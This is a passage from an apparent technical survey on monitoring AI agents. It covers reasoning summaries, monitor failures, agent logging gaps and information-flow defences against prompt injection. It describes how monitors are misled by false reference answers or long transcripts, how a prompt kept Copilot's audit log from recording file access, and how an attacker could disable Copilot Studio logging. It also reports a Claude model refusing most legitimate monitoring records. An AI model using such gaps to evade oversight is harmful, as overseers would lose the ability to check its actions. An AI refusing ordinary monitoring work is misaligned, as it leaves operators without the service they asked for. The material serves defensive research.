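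Li and colleagues ran experiments only on Tiers I and II. They describe plausible risks for the other two tiers but didn't measure them.

One of their experiments shows that access to the raw reasoning doesn't guarantee good monitoring. A smaller model looked for security flaws in code, and a jury of three OpenAI models rated each analysis correct, partly correct or incorrect. The jury had the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. For DeepSeek-14B, the jury's ratings matched the human labels in 42% of 59 cases, while rating every analysis correct would have matched 53%.

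Across three models, the jury recognized only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. According to one incorrect analysis, a text containing null characters would overflow a buffer, but all the functions involved stop reading at the first null. The jury unanimously accepted the claim. A human expert with the same material rejected it, so the material contained enough evidence to find the error. When Li and colleagues required the jury to quote code for each step of an alleged flaw, it instead called almost none of the analyses correct.

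### What developers release

Companies that use Claude or OpenAI's models usually get Tier III. Anthropic's documentation describes the reasoning text that Claude returns as a summary, "never the raw chain of thought". Claude also returns an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which a harness passes back on the next turn but can't read. Developers can switch the summary off, and Anthropic's *Building with extended thinking* says it is off by default for Claude Mythos Preview. AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions* says the earlier Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, while the Claude 4 models return a summary.

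OpenAI also offers summaries and hides the reasoning itself, according to *Human-AI Chain-of-Thought, a collaborative workspace for sensemaking, visualization, steering, validation, and trust* (2026). The Chinese models Kimi K3, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GLM-5.3 return the reasoning text. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own hardware can also read the activations, so it can monitor that model more closely than it can monitor Claude or GPT, whose raw reasoning only the developer can check.

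Sometimes the summary is empty. In *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), a study of human rights cases, OpenAI's summaries were blank in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases under three prompt settings, although the model had used thousands of reasoning tokens. In the forum thread *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, OpenAI staff confirmed that the older o3 model sometimes left out summaries, particularly when a request included tools, so agents may be more affected. A text classifier would probably score an empty string as safe, so the harness should report a missing summary as a failure.

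Even when summaries arrive, they can mislead. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) found that Claude's full reasoning was about five times as long as the summary shown, and that one summary presented a value as definite when the reasoning had recalled it only tentatively.

### When extra information misleads a monitor

No single figure can describe how much a summary loses, because a summary's value depends on who reads it and what else they can see. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) cites an "observability ladder" by Algaba and colleagues, who tested how well a reader could predict whether a model's answer was correct. The benefit of adding a reasoning summary or the full reasoning changed substantially with the strength of the reader and with whether the reader could see the prompt. Yeadon and colleagues point out that a reader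 can make such predictions partly by judging how hard the question is, without checking the reasoning.

Eight models looked for errors in 237 solutions to physics questions. The reasoning they saw stayed the same while the other information varied. Without a reference answer, their balanced accuracy (the average of the share of flawed solutions they caught and the share of sound solutions they passed) was 64%. It rose to 71% with a reference answer labelled as unverified and to 80% with the same answer labelled as correct.

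Giving the monitors the verified answer mostly made them better at comparing answers. Their recall rose by 30 percentage points on solutions that reached a wrong answer, but fell by 8 points on the 24 solutions that reached the right answer despite an error in the reasoning. The drop could be due to chance. These 24 cases most closely resemble an agent that produces an acceptable result by unacceptable means.

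Yeadon and colleagues then took flawed solutions and told seven of the monitors that each solution's own wrong answer was the verified one. The share of these solutions that the monitors flagged was 66 percentage points lower than when they were given the true answer, and 39 points lower than when they were given no reference answer. Even Claude Fable 5, a strong monitor, flagged 83% of the solutions with no reference answer and 19% with the false one. In 177 cases, a monitor had located the exact error when it worked without a reference answer. When given the false answer, it passed the solution in 98 of those cases.

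A summary placed alongside the original could have a similar effect. If it describes a task as "completed and approved", a monitor might accept this and read the transcript less critically. The physics experiment didn't test summaries, but its results are a reason to have the monitor judge the original before it sees anyone else's conclusion.

### Explanations generated from activations

Activations are lists of numbers, so a monitor that reads text needs them translated first. A natural language autoencoder is a pair of models trained to do this. One writes a short English explanation of an activation, and the other tries to reconstruct the activation from the explanation. Developers usually judge the pair by how accurate the reconstruction is.

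Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, proves that a good reconstruction doesn't guarantee an explanation that a monitor can rely on. Suppose the model that writes the explanation swapped the words "approved" and "refused" throughout, and the model that reconstructs the original from it learned to swap them back. The reconstruction would be just as accurate, but a monitor reading the explanation would mistake approvals for refusals and refusals for approvals.

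Denamganaï then compared monitors that had different evidence about the same conversations. For each conversation, a model wrote a true account and several false ones that changed one or two details. In the sales office, for example, the true account might mention a 12% price rise and a false one a 15% rise. Monitors had to rank the true account first. A score of 100% means a perfect ranking, and 0% means the monitor did no better than when it was given explanations or transcripts from the wrong conversations.

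A judge model scored 92% to 100% when it read the transcript, but 12% when it read explanations of Qwen2.5-7B's activations and about 25% when it read explanations of Gemma-3-12B's. The explanations did convey the topic. Monitors scored 58% to 74% for Qwen when they had to pick out the right conversation instead of the right details. Such an explanation might show that an agent was emailing customers about prices, but not whether an employee had approved the email.

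The transcript had a built-in advantage because the true accounts described the conversation, and an activation can't contain more information about that than the transcript does. Explanations would be most useful for facts that aren't in the transcript. Denamganaï tested one such fact, whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on activations, could detect this. The explanations never mentioned the hint, and monitors that read them recovered little of the information. For this fact, a probe's score would be more useful to a monitor than an explanation in English.

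### Clean summaries that pass on hostility

A summary can lose the wording a classifier recognises and still influence the next agent. Wang, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *State Contamination in Memory-Augmented LLM Agents*, call this "memory laundering". They simulated online discussions in which agents replied one after another. They instructed the first agent to be either hostile or constructive and kept everything else the same, including the later agents' neutral instructions. Each later agent received a running summary of the discussion and the message it was replying to.

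The Detoxify classifier scored every message and summary for toxicity from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.5. A summary might describe an insult as "the discussion has become heated, with participants expressing strong disagreement", which scores below the threshold.

The *sub-threshold propagation gap* measures how much hostility gets past such a check. Let M be the summary and v the next message. The gap is a difference between two averages, both limited to cases where the summary scored below the threshold τ:

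SPG(τ) = E[tox(v) | tox(M) < τ, hostile start] − E[tox(v) | tox(M) < τ, constructive start]

In 200 pairs of discussions between GPT-4o-mini agents, every summary scored below 0.5, so a monitor that checked only the summaries would have flagged none of the discussions. The next messages averaged 0.141 after a hostile start and 0.001 after a constructive one.

The later agents also saw the previous message, so not all of that gap comes from the summaries. When they saw only the summary, the gap was 0.097, but the average increase in toxicity across all later messages was only 0.012. These two figures should be close because every summary was clean, so the effect of the summary alone is uncertain. It also varies between models, and with Llama-3.1-8B the gap was 0.015 (standard error 0.008).

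The classifier might also have done better with a lower threshold. Wang and colleagues report that at least 99% of summaries scored below 0.03, but this is hard to reconcile with the average of 0.085 they report for summaries that followed a hostile start. If no summary scored above 0.5, at least 12% of those must have scored above 0.03 to produce that average. Summaries that followed a constructive start averaged 0.0007, so a lower threshold would probably have caught some of the summaries that followed a hostile start, with few false alarms.

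Wang and colleagues then compared cleaning the finished summary with cleaning each message before the summariser read it:

| Treatment | Gap | Average rise in toxicity | Toxicity at the 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.140 | 0.168 | 0.93 |
| Rewrite toxic summaries | 0.086 | 0.024 | 0.41 |
| Keep toxic content out of the summary | 0.103 | 0.041 | 0.68 |
| Redact toxic messages before summarising | 0.0004 | 0.003 | 0.26 |
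| Rewrite toxic messages before summarising | 0.0006 | 0.007 | 0.28 |

Cleaning the messages first worked better on every measure. Part of the advantage came from removing insults from the transcript that later agents read, which is separate from any effect on summaries. In the second row, toxicity fell even though a filter set at 0.5 should have had no summaries to rewrite, so those runs probably differed in some other way. The case for cleaning first is still strong, since a filter can't catch a summary that scores below its threshold.

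In memory laundering, the later agents reacted to something in the summary, so the evidence was still there, but the classifier didn't recognise it. Anwar and colleagues call this an information gap. A better monitor might have found the evidence, whereas when compaction drops a rule, the information is gone.

### Evidence buried in long transcripts

Full transcripts have a serious drawback for monitors, which is their length. Yang, Muhamed and colleagues (2026), in *Paranoid Monitors*, tested seven Claude models as monitors of an agent that reads a user's emails and pays her debts to friends. They padded the records with harmless searches until the longest exceeded 50,000 tokens, and inserted one of four violations:

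- The agent pays an address that differs by one letter from the one the user gave.
- The user asks it to pay the "Logistics Lead", and it pays the wrong person.
- It splits a prohibited payment of $9,500 into three of $3,100.
- It takes money from the dining budget although the user allowed only the resort budget.

Each monitor gave a suspicion score from 1 to 5. The *suspicion gap* is the average score for records with a violation minus the average for matching records without one. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the gap shrank to almost zero in the longest records because its scores for harmless records rose, not because it scored everything low.

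Yang and colleagues then split the task between two models. One read the full record and extracted the relevant facts into a ledger, and the other judged only the ledger. With Sonnet 4.5, the suspicion gap in the longest records rose above 1.5 for most violations. All seven models improved at detecting payments from the wrong budget, but the weakest, Claude 3.5 Haiku, gained little on the harder tasks.

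The comparison favours the ledger because its extraction prompts were tailored to each violation, while the ordinary monitor had to look for anything suspicious. The ordinary monitor's instructions also included the line "Actions without explicit authorizations are not suspicious", which would make it less likely to flag a payment from the wrong budget. A fairer test would give both monitors the same rules. Record length still mattered for the mistyped address and the split payment, which the ordinary monitor separated much better in short records. All seven models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better.

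The ledger also prevented unexpected refusals. Claude Haiku 4.5 refused to assess 80% to 100% of the records with split payments, apparently because it mistook the task for a request to help with money laundering, but it didn't refuse to extract facts in neutral language. That language sometimes hid the danger from the second model, which then gave the split payments lower scores. For example, the entry "three payments of $3,100" is accurate, but the second model needs the limit to identify why it matters.

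Long records are hard for people too. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who checked models' reasoning for errors complained that it was too long and had no summary. But a summary may not improve their judgment. In *Explaining Too Much?* (Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues, 2026), 559 people solved logic problems with an AI's help. Those who saw a summary of its reasoning did about as well as those who saw only its answer.

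### Three designs and what they miss

A monitor can judge the original, judge a summary, or judge a summary and open the original when necessary. Suppose it has to check 1,000 transcripts of 50,000 tokens each, 100 of them unsafe. Each summary has 2,000 tokens. Signs of trouble survive in the summaries of 60 unsafe transcripts, and 40 safe ones also look suspicious. The table assumes that the monitor makes no mistakes when it reads an original:

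| Design | Tokens the monitor reads | Unsafe caught (of 100) | Safe flagged (of 900) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge the original | 50 million | 100 | 0 |
| Judge the summary | 2 million | 60 | 40 |
| Judge the summary, open suspicious originals | 7 million | 60 | 0 |
| The same, plus a random 10% of the rest | 11.5 million | 64 | 0 |

The first row is too optimistic, because a real monitor can miss evidence in a transcript this long or become suspicious of everything. The design in that row is also the most expensive.

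Judging summaries is cheap only if the summaries already exist, for example because the harness made them during compaction. Those summaries are written for the agent's task and often leave out rules that a monitor needs. A summary written for the monitor, like the ledger, requires another model to read all 50 million tokens first. The ledger's advantage is therefore accuracy, and any savings have to come from using a cheaper model to extract the facts.

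In the third design, access to the originals removes the false alarms but catches no additional unsafe transcripts. The monitor opens an original only if its summary looks suspicious, and the summaries of the 40 missed cases look harmless. Random checks find a few of these cases, but catching 90 of the 100 unsafe transcripts this way would require opening three quarters of the remaining transcripts.

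A better trigger doesn't depend on the summary. The harness could open the original whenever an agent is about to email someone outside the company or make a payment. In the sales office, the call to `send_email` would prompt the monitor to look up the employee's request, where it would find "Ask me before anything goes out". The monitor could search for the relevant messages instead of reading the whole history, which would reduce cost and the errors that come with long inputs.

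The monitor should also show where its evidence comes from. *Investigating CoT Monitorability in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) required monitors to support each verdict with quotations and kept only reports whose quotations exactly matched the original text. Software can do this check with little computation. For human reviewers, *ReasoningLens* (2026) turns long reasoning into an interactive graph with several levels of detail. An outside monitor of Claude or OpenAI's models can open the original messages and tool calls but not the original reasoning.

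### Checking before the summary is written

An operator can avoid some of these tradeoffs by placing a monitor before the summariser, to check each message or tool result when it arrives, while the wording is intact and the text is usually short. The harness could then store the verdict in a typed field next to the summary, so a later rewrite can't remove it. In the discussion experiment, a monitor at this point would have received the insults themselves.

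This monitor would miss anything that looks harmless one piece at a time, such as the three payments of $3,100. Catching those takes a second monitor that keeps a running ledger. The ledger can omit some details, but according to *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026), two histories that require different verdicts must never produce the same entry.

A monitor may need only a trusted yes or no to confirm an approval, without seeing the password or message that established it. If the agent handles several tasks, the summary entry also has to identify which one the approval covers. Otherwise an employee's approval of one customer notice could let the agent send a different one.

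## Gaps in agent logs

A monitor can check a summary against the log, but the log is also an incomplete record of what happened. Developers choose what to log before anyone knows which details will matter, and faults in the logging software can leave out more.

### From a tool call to a log entry

When the second agent in the sales office sent its email, the harness held these details:

```json
{
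  "trace_id": "41c0",
  "started_by": "brief from first agent",
  "operation": "execute_tool",
  "tool": "send_email",
  "call_id": "call_02",
  "arguments": {
    "to": "k40-customers",
    "subject": "K-40 price change",
    "body": "From 1 March the K-40 costs 12% more."
  },
  "result": {"delivered": 212, "rejected": 3}
}
```

By the time a monitor opens the log, only this may be left:

```json
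{
  "trace_id": "97be",
  "operation": "execute_tool",
  "tool": "send_email",
  "call_id": "call_02"
}
```

The trace ID is an identifier shared by all entries that belong to one request, and together those entries form a trace. The table gives one possible loss at each stage of logging, assuming that the other stages work perfectly:

| Stage | What the software does | Possible loss in the sales office |
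|---|---|---|
| Capture | A hook in the harness, or a gateway outside it, detects the call | The developers wrote `send_email` themselves and forgot to add a hook, so there is no entry |
| Selection | Copies chosen fields into the entry | The entry names the tool but omits the recipients and the text |
| Redaction | Replaces sensitive values | "k40-customers" becomes "[removed]", which could stand for customers or colleagues |
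| Truncation | Shortens long values | The agent had pasted the supplier's message at the end, and the cut removes "not confirmed" |
| Sampling | Keeps a share of all traces | If the software keeps one in ten, the email has a 90% chance of leaving no entry |
| Export | Sends entries to a server in batches | The harness crashes while the entry is still in memory |
| Joining | Links entries that share an identifier | The second agent's entries have a new trace ID, so nothing connects the email to the employee's request |

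Redaction leaves a visible gap, but a call without a hook leaves no trace, and truncated text can look complete unless the software marks where it was cut.

Sampling also limits recall. If the software keeps a random tenth of all traces, a monitor that reads only the log can catch about 10% of unsafe actions at best. Sampling each entry separately at the same rate would be worse, because the five records that track the price rise from the supplier's email to the customers would all survive only one time in 100,000.

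A log can also show an action that never took place. *Soei* (Khan and K S, 2026) analysed 45 sessions with the coding agent in VS Code Copilot, from one developer's computer. Of 3,548 requests to edit a file, 40 (1.1%) failed or had no recorded result. A log that captured only the requests would show all 3,548 as completed edits.

### What OpenTelemetry records by default

OpenTelemetry's conventions for generative AI give developers a shared set of field names. Each operation, such as a model call or a tool call, produces a record called a span. The conventions sort the fields by how strongly they call for them:

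| Operation | Required | Recommended | Only if the developer opts in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model call | Operation, provider | Responding model, token counts, reason the output ended | Messages, system instructions, tool descriptions |
| Tool call | Operation | Tool name, call ID | Arguments, result |

Software must also record the error type if an operation fails and, for model calls, a conversation ID if one is available. By default, the log contains none of the agent's text.

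For production systems that need the text, the conventions recommend storing it separately, under its own access controls, and putting a reference in the span. They don't yet define a common format for these references. An upload hook can store the text and add the reference. The hook should run even for spans that sampling discards, so some stored text may have no log entry pointing to it. The hook can also alter messages before the software logs them, so the logged version may differ from what the model received.

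OpenTelemetry's generative AI conventions are still unstable, with a status of "Development". Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that the project moved them to a separate repository in June 2026, which had no official release by 21 August. The old page, *Generative AI semantic conventions*, now only redirects readers. To avoid breaking existing systems, software built on version 1.36.0 or earlier should keep using its old field names unless the operator switches. Two agents that both follow the conventions may therefore log the same event differently. A monitor that looks for a field under the wrong version's name will find nothing, and should treat the value as unknown instead of absent.

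### The Microsoft 365 Copilot audit gap

Microsoft 365 Copilot is an assistant that can answer questions using a company's documents and emails. According to Microsoft's documentation, each interaction has an audit record that lists every file or other resource Copilot accessed and any sensitivity label attached to it. The record identifies the messages by number but doesn't contain their text, so an investigator depends heavily on the list of files.

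On 4 July 2025, while testing a product for the security-training company Pistachio, the security researcher Zack Korman found that Copilot's audit log could omit a file Copilot had accessed. As he explains in Pistachio's *Copilot Broke Your Audit Log, but Microsoft Won’t Tell You*, the log normally showed the access when he asked Copilot to summarise a file, but the access didn't appear when he also asked Copilot not to link to the file. A departing employee could have used this to read confidential files without leaving the usual trace.

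Korman reported the fault to Microsoft immediately. By 10 July Copilot's behaviour had changed, although according to Microsoft's case page engineers were still trying to reproduce the problem. On 2 August Microsoft told him that a full fix would arrive on 17 August and that he could publish the next day.

Korman and Microsoft then disagreed about whether to tell customers. Korman wanted a CVE, an entry in the public catalogue of security flaws. Microsoft first replied that it issues CVEs when customers have to take action, and that this fix would install automatically. When Korman pointed to Microsoft's published policy, the company explained that it had rated the flaw "important", not "critical". Korman concedes that this was consistent with the policy but thinks the policy is wrong. On 14 August Microsoft told him that it had no plans to disclose the problem. The fix doesn't restore missing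 log entries, and Korman objected that customers might be relying on incomplete logs for investigations, lawsuits or compliance with health-privacy law.

Good evidence shows that the fault existed and that the fix worked, at least in one test. Korman published a normal record and a faulty one, and Microsoft accepted the report. He also learned that Michael Bargury, chief technology officer of the security company Zenity, had disclosed the same problem a year earlier. After the fix, Office 365 for IT Pros' *Microsoft Fixes Copilot Audit Records* repeated the test with a request for no link or reference, and the record listed the files.

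The pattern suggests that the software built the list of files from the links in Copilot's reply instead of from the file accesses, but neither account includes an explanation from Microsoft. Korman ruled out another explanation, that Copilot was reusing a file it had already opened for the user, because the trick worked on any file.

Nobody has published how often files went missing from the logs in ordinary use. Korman believes that most customers' logs were affected because he found the fault by accident. He couldn't show a case of it happening by accident because Copilot had truncated his chat history. The AI Incident Database's entry, *Incident 1218*, adds no independent evidence because Korman's post is its only source.

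### Unlogged changes in Copilot Studio

In the Copilot case, details of an access were missing. In Copilot Studio, Microsoft's tool for building agents, whole events were. Datadog Security Labs' *Uncovering agent logging gaps in Copilot Studio* (2026) reports tests from August 2025 in which researchers changed an agent's settings and waited 24 hours for the log entries. Four kinds of change that Microsoft's documentation listed as logged left no entry:

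- changing how users have to sign in to the agent
- changing the settings of App Insights, which can record its conversations
- sharing the agent with other users
- publishing a new version

Datadog describes how an attacker with editing rights could combine these gaps. The attacker could remove the sign-in requirement, switch off conversation logging and publish the agent, then question it anonymously about company data. Microsoft's usual record of Copilot interactions wouldn't cover the conversation, because that record requires a signed-in user. Datadog demonstrated the missing log entries but doesn't report a real attack.

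Microsoft rated this problem "important" too and fixed it by 5 October 2025. Datadog confirmed that all four events then appeared, but by 13 November the sign-in and App Insights events had stopped again. After another attempted fix, one of the two appeared only some of the time. On 2 March 2026 Microsoft said its engineers couldn't reproduce the problem. Both events were still unreliable when Datadog published its report on 10 March.

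Datadog recommends searching for these two events to detect tampering. Either event is useful evidence of a change, but while the logging is unreliable, a search that finds neither is only weak evidence that nothing changed. Operators can repeat Datadog's test by making a harmless change at regular intervals and checking that it reaches the log.

### Losing the link between an action and its cause

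Each entry in a trace normally identifies the operation that started it. In the sales office, a monitor could use these links to work back from `send_email` to the first agent's brief and then to the employee's request.

This works only if the first agent includes the trace ID in the handoff. If it passes on only text, the second agent's harness starts a new trace, in which the earliest instruction is "Email all K-40 customers". The monitor can still see the action, but it can't see that the action came from a request with a condition. The call ID doesn't help, since it connects the call only to its result.

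Without a shared identifier, a monitor might match sessions by time. Khan and K S tested this on 24 pairs of sessions in which a file written in the first was read in the second. A rule that linked sessions less than ten minutes apart found only 6 of the pairs (25%), because the typical file was read 8.8 days after it was written. Khan and K S report that their own method finds all 24, but this is true by definition because the method produced the list. It also matches file paths, not contents, so some of the links may be false.

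A person started these sessions, often days apart. Agents that delegate automatically do so within seconds, so timing should work better for them, unless many delegate at once.

The November 2026 survey of agent logs by Wang and colleagues also finds that logging systems usually record individual model and tool calls in detail but record interactions between agents less consistently. Even if a log records what happened on each side of a handoff, it also needs to show who delegated to whom. Like permissions, reasoning is often missing. Some tools reconstruct an agent's likely reasoning from its inputs and outputs, but a monitor should treat the result as a guess. The survey covers published research, so commercial products may have different gaps.

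Converting logs from several systems to one format doesn't necessarily make them comparable. For example, "completed" might mean that a tool returned a result in one system and that the agent considered the task finished in another. Khan and K S found that the second meaning can be misleading. Of 322 to-do items that the agent marked as completed after editing files, 186 (57.8%) had no recorded check, such as a test or a run of the program, between the edits and the completion. Their software couldn't detect checks that the developer made outside the agent, and it counted a failed test as a check, so the figure measures how often evidence was missing, not how much of the work was faulty.

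A monitoring tool can also lose the early history of long sessions when it restarts. Khan and K S considered a tool that reloads only 2 MiB of each transcript. Only six of the 45 transcripts were longer than that, but according to the abstract, 48.1% of all the data lay beyond the limit. In the results section, 48.1% is instead the six transcripts' total share of the data, including the part within the limit. If that is correct, the tool would lose about 32% of the data.

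Even an intact trace shows only which operation started which. The first agent read several supplier emails before it wrote the brief, and the trace wouldn't show which email the price came from. The trust labels in the next section address this problem.

### Logging inside the agent or at its boundary

Most of the systems in the survey log from inside the agent's own software. Others intercept traffic at a tool, a gateway or the operating system:

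| | Inside the agent's software | At the tool, gateway or system |
|---|---|---|
| Records well | Prompts, written reasoning, the agent's identity | Requests that reached the tool and their effects |
| Often misses | Actions of programs that lack hooks, such as a script the agent starts | The user's request and the agent's reasons |
| Main difficulty | Each framework needs its own hooks | Someone has to match each request to an agent |
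| Example | AgentTrace, which wraps the agent's Python functions | AgentSight, which monitors encrypted connections and the operating system's kernel |

In the sales office, the agent might start a script that sends the email directly instead of calling `send_email`. The harness's logs would show the command that started the script but might not include the email itself. The mail server would record the email, but not the employee's instruction, "Ask me before anything goes out".

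Using both would give the monitor two partly independent sources, as long as they share an identifier. A mismatch between them would also be a warning sign. Wang and colleagues found only a few systems that combine the two.

A second record could have exposed the gap in Microsoft 365 Copilot's logging. When a person opens a file in SharePoint, Microsoft's document store, the audit log contains a file-access event. Korman notes that when Copilot opens the file for the user, the log is designed to show a Copilot interaction instead. He considers this reasonable because the user never opened the file directly. But if the Copilot record omitted the file, investigators had no file-access event to compare it with. An additional event naming Copilot as the reader would have given them that comparison without implying that the user had opened the file.

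A boundary log is also harder for the agent, or someone controlling it, to switch off. In Datadog's scenario, an attacker who could edit the agent could also disable its conversation logging. Separate permissions for the agent and its logs would prevent this. Signed records, covered later, can reveal changes to existing entries but can't recover events that no software captured.

### Reasons to record less

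A complete log can expose secrets. Khan and K S found strings that looked like passwords or access keys in 1,326 records, spread over 16 of the 45 sessions. Of these records, 44 were messages from the developer. The other 1,282 were the agent's messages and tool arguments, in which it had repeated the strings or used them in commands. Many of the matches may be harmless, because only 208 fitted a distinctive key format. Those 208 came from five different keys, which anyone with access to the logs could have copied.

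Logs can also create legal work. Office 365 for IT Pros cites a warning from the law firm Redgrave that if records show which files Copilot consulted, the other side in a lawsuit may demand those files, even if Copilot opened them only briefly. OpenTelemetry lists storage costs, regulation and the need for separate access rules as further reasons to leave out text by default.

Khan and K S's own log leaves out all messages, commands and file contents to avoid storing secrets. It takes up 20% of the space of the original transcripts, and a search for credentials found none. However, a monitor could use the log to detect that an agent had edited a file and then run a test, but not that the user had forbidden the edit.

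An operator can reduce this conflict by having software work out the facts a monitor needs before it removes the text. In the sales office, the entry could look like this:

```json
{
  "trace_id": "41c0",
  "tool": "send_email",
  "status": "delivered",
  "recipients": {"count": 212, "location": "outside company"},
  "approval_required": true,
  "approval_id": null,
  "removed": ["to", "subject", "body"],
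  "content_ref": "restricted-store/8d21"
}
```

This entry omits the customers' addresses and the email's text, but a monitor could immediately see that the agent had written to outsiders without a required approval. An authorised reviewer could then follow the reference to the full email. The approach works only for facts that the developers expected to need, so the unconfirmed price, for example, would be visible only in the stored originals.

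Wang and colleagues suggest removing one type of record at a time and measuring how the analysis changes, to find out which fields are necessary. They also suggest recording more detail once something looks suspicious, though this can't recover what happened before then.

### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act sets logging duties for high-risk AI systems, which include many systems used in hiring and credit scoring. An agent that sends customer notices would probably not count as high-risk. The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. According to the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping*, these records must help people identify risks and substantial changes to the system, and monitor it once it is in use. For most systems, the article doesn't list which fields to record, so developers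 still have to decide whether they need to keep prompts or tool arguments.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. The regulation took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. It moved the date for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. For high-risk systems covered by EU product-safety laws, the duties apply from 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

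According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs*, providers of high-risk systems will have to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other laws, particularly on data protection, require otherwise. The compliance notes in BAUER GROUP's *Record-Keeping* list a similar six-month duty under Article 26 for organisations that use the systems.

Default settings may not meet these requirements. Microsoft keeps audit logs of interactions with other companies' AI applications for 180 days, and only if the customer switches on paid logging. This period is one to four days shorter than six calendar months, so a company that relied on these logs alone for a high-risk system would not keep them long enough.

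## Trust labels that follow data through an agent

A summary or log entry often omits the source of a statement because the source is one more detail to copy. Information-flow control attaches the source to the data. Software labels every value that enters the system, computes a label for anything made from those values, and checks the labels before the agent acts. Dorothy Denning published the underlying mathematics in 1976. Researchers now apply information-flow control to agents mainly to stop prompt injection, in which a hostile web page or email contains instructions meant to take over the agent.

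### How labels combine

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, give each value two labels. One records whether the value is trusted, and the other lists who may read it. If a program or model makes z from x and y, then

label(z) = label(x) ⊔ label(y)

The join, written ⊔, combines two labels by keeping the lower trust and the stricter secrecy. One untrusted input makes the output untrusted, and only people who may read every input may read the output.

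Suppose an employee asks an agent, "How do we pay Halvorsen's 4,000-euro invoice?" The agent finds a web page that gives a bank account, and a model summarises the request and the page together:

| Data | Trust | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Employee's request | Trusted | Employee and finance team |
| Web page | Untrusted | Anyone |
| Summary of both | Untrusted | Employee and finance team |

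The summary may be accurate, but software can't determine which of its words the page influenced, so the whole summary is untrusted. If the payment tool accepts only trusted data, the harness blocks the payment or asks the employee. The employee can still read the summary, and the original request keeps its own label.

Costa and colleagues describe two basic policies. A consequential action, such as a payment, may go ahead only if the decision to act and the details of the action are both trusted. A tool may send data only to people on the data's reader list. The second policy limits what an agent can leak if a hostile page hijacks it, but doesn't prevent the hijacking.

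In the sales office, the supplier's email would make the agent's context untrusted, and "internal only" would become a reader list limited to the office. The customer notice would inherit both labels and violate both policies, even though the brief had dropped the restriction. The harness would have to pass the labels along with the brief, as typed handoffs do with audience lists.

### Enforcement outside the model

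Costa and colleagues built these rules into FIDES, which computes the labels in software and checks each tool call before running it. The model can't change a label because it can only write text and request calls.

A simple version of this design soon becomes impractical, because one untrusted email in the conversation makes every later decision untrusted. FIDES therefore keeps such data out of the main model's sight. If a user asks for a summary of three emails to go to a colleague on Slack, FIDES works as follows:

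1. A tool fetches the emails. FIDES stores the text in a variable and shows the main model only the variable's name.
2. The main model asks a second, quarantined model to summarise the variable. The quarantined model has no tools, and its summary goes into another variable.
3. The main model requests a Slack message with the second variable as its body, and the software inserts the text.

The main model never reads the emails, so its choice of tool and recipient stays trusted. A policy can require a trusted recipient while allowing an untrusted message body. A hostile email could distort the summary but couldn't change who receives it.

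FIDES can also restrict the quarantined model to a yes-or-no answer. An attacker might change that answer but can't fit an instruction into one bit, so a policy may allow the answer to influence a consequential action.

*Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti et al., 2025) introduced CaMeL, which fixes the plan in advance. *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains that one model receives only the user's request and writes the plan as a restricted Python program. An interpreter runs the program and keeps tags on each value that record where it came from and who may read it. Before each tool call, a policy checks these tags and allows or denies the call.

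Outside data can determine which of the plan's existing branches the agent follows, but it can't add new steps. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) points out that an attacker can still corrupt the data used in a legitimate step, for example by changing the address on an email that the agent was already going to send. The policies on data are meant to prevent this.

### Security, completed tasks and approvals

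FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks, when its policies were on. Some attacks succeeded without the policies, so hiding data was not enough alone. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL eliminated nearly all the attacks in the same benchmark.

Reports seem to conflict on how these defences affect ordinary work. Under enforced policies, FIDES completed 8% more tasks than a basic agent with GPT-4o and 16% more with OpenAI's o1. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* describes CaMeL's task performance as comparable to that of an undefended agent. But *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) puts the loss from such defences at up to 30%.

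Part of the explanation is the choice of comparison. The 8% and 16% gains are relative to a basic agent under the same policies. Kolluri and colleagues note that earlier studies also compared labelled agents, which had to work without any human approval, with undefended agents that could do anything. Many real products ask a person to approve consequential actions, so the researchers counted how many approvals each design needed. They also built Prudentia, a version of FIDES that tells the model about the labels and policies so that it can plan around them. These are the AgentDojo results with OpenAI's o3-mini:

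| Agent | Tasks completed with no approvals | Approvals across all completed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| No labels, approval for every consequential action | 24.3% | 48.2 |
| Labels and policies only | 35.5% | 32.4 |
| FIDES | 50.1% | 18.8 |
| Prudentia | 59.1% | about 17 |

With the newer o4-mini, Prudentia needed about half as many approvals as FIDES (19.2 compared with 36.8) but completed slightly fewer tasks (73.2% compared with 75.7%).

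Kolluri and colleagues assume that people approve legitimate actions and stop attacks. Few people refused a dangerous command in Anthropic's test of permission prompts, which gives reason to doubt this assumption. But refusals were more common early in a session, so people may pay closer attention to an agent that rarely asks for permission.

FIDES's security guarantee covers where data goes, but an outsider may still learn something from what the agent does. If an agent emails a supplier only when a secret budget is large enough, the email reveals something about the budget. Costa and colleagues chose not to block such inferences because doing so would rule out almost any public action after the agent had read a secret. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) proves a stronger property for agents written in its own small formal language, where changing untrusted data can't affect any value labelled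 trusted. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists three gaps in CaMeL: CaMeL trusts the first prompt, attackers can manipulate its output, and side channels such as timing can leak information.

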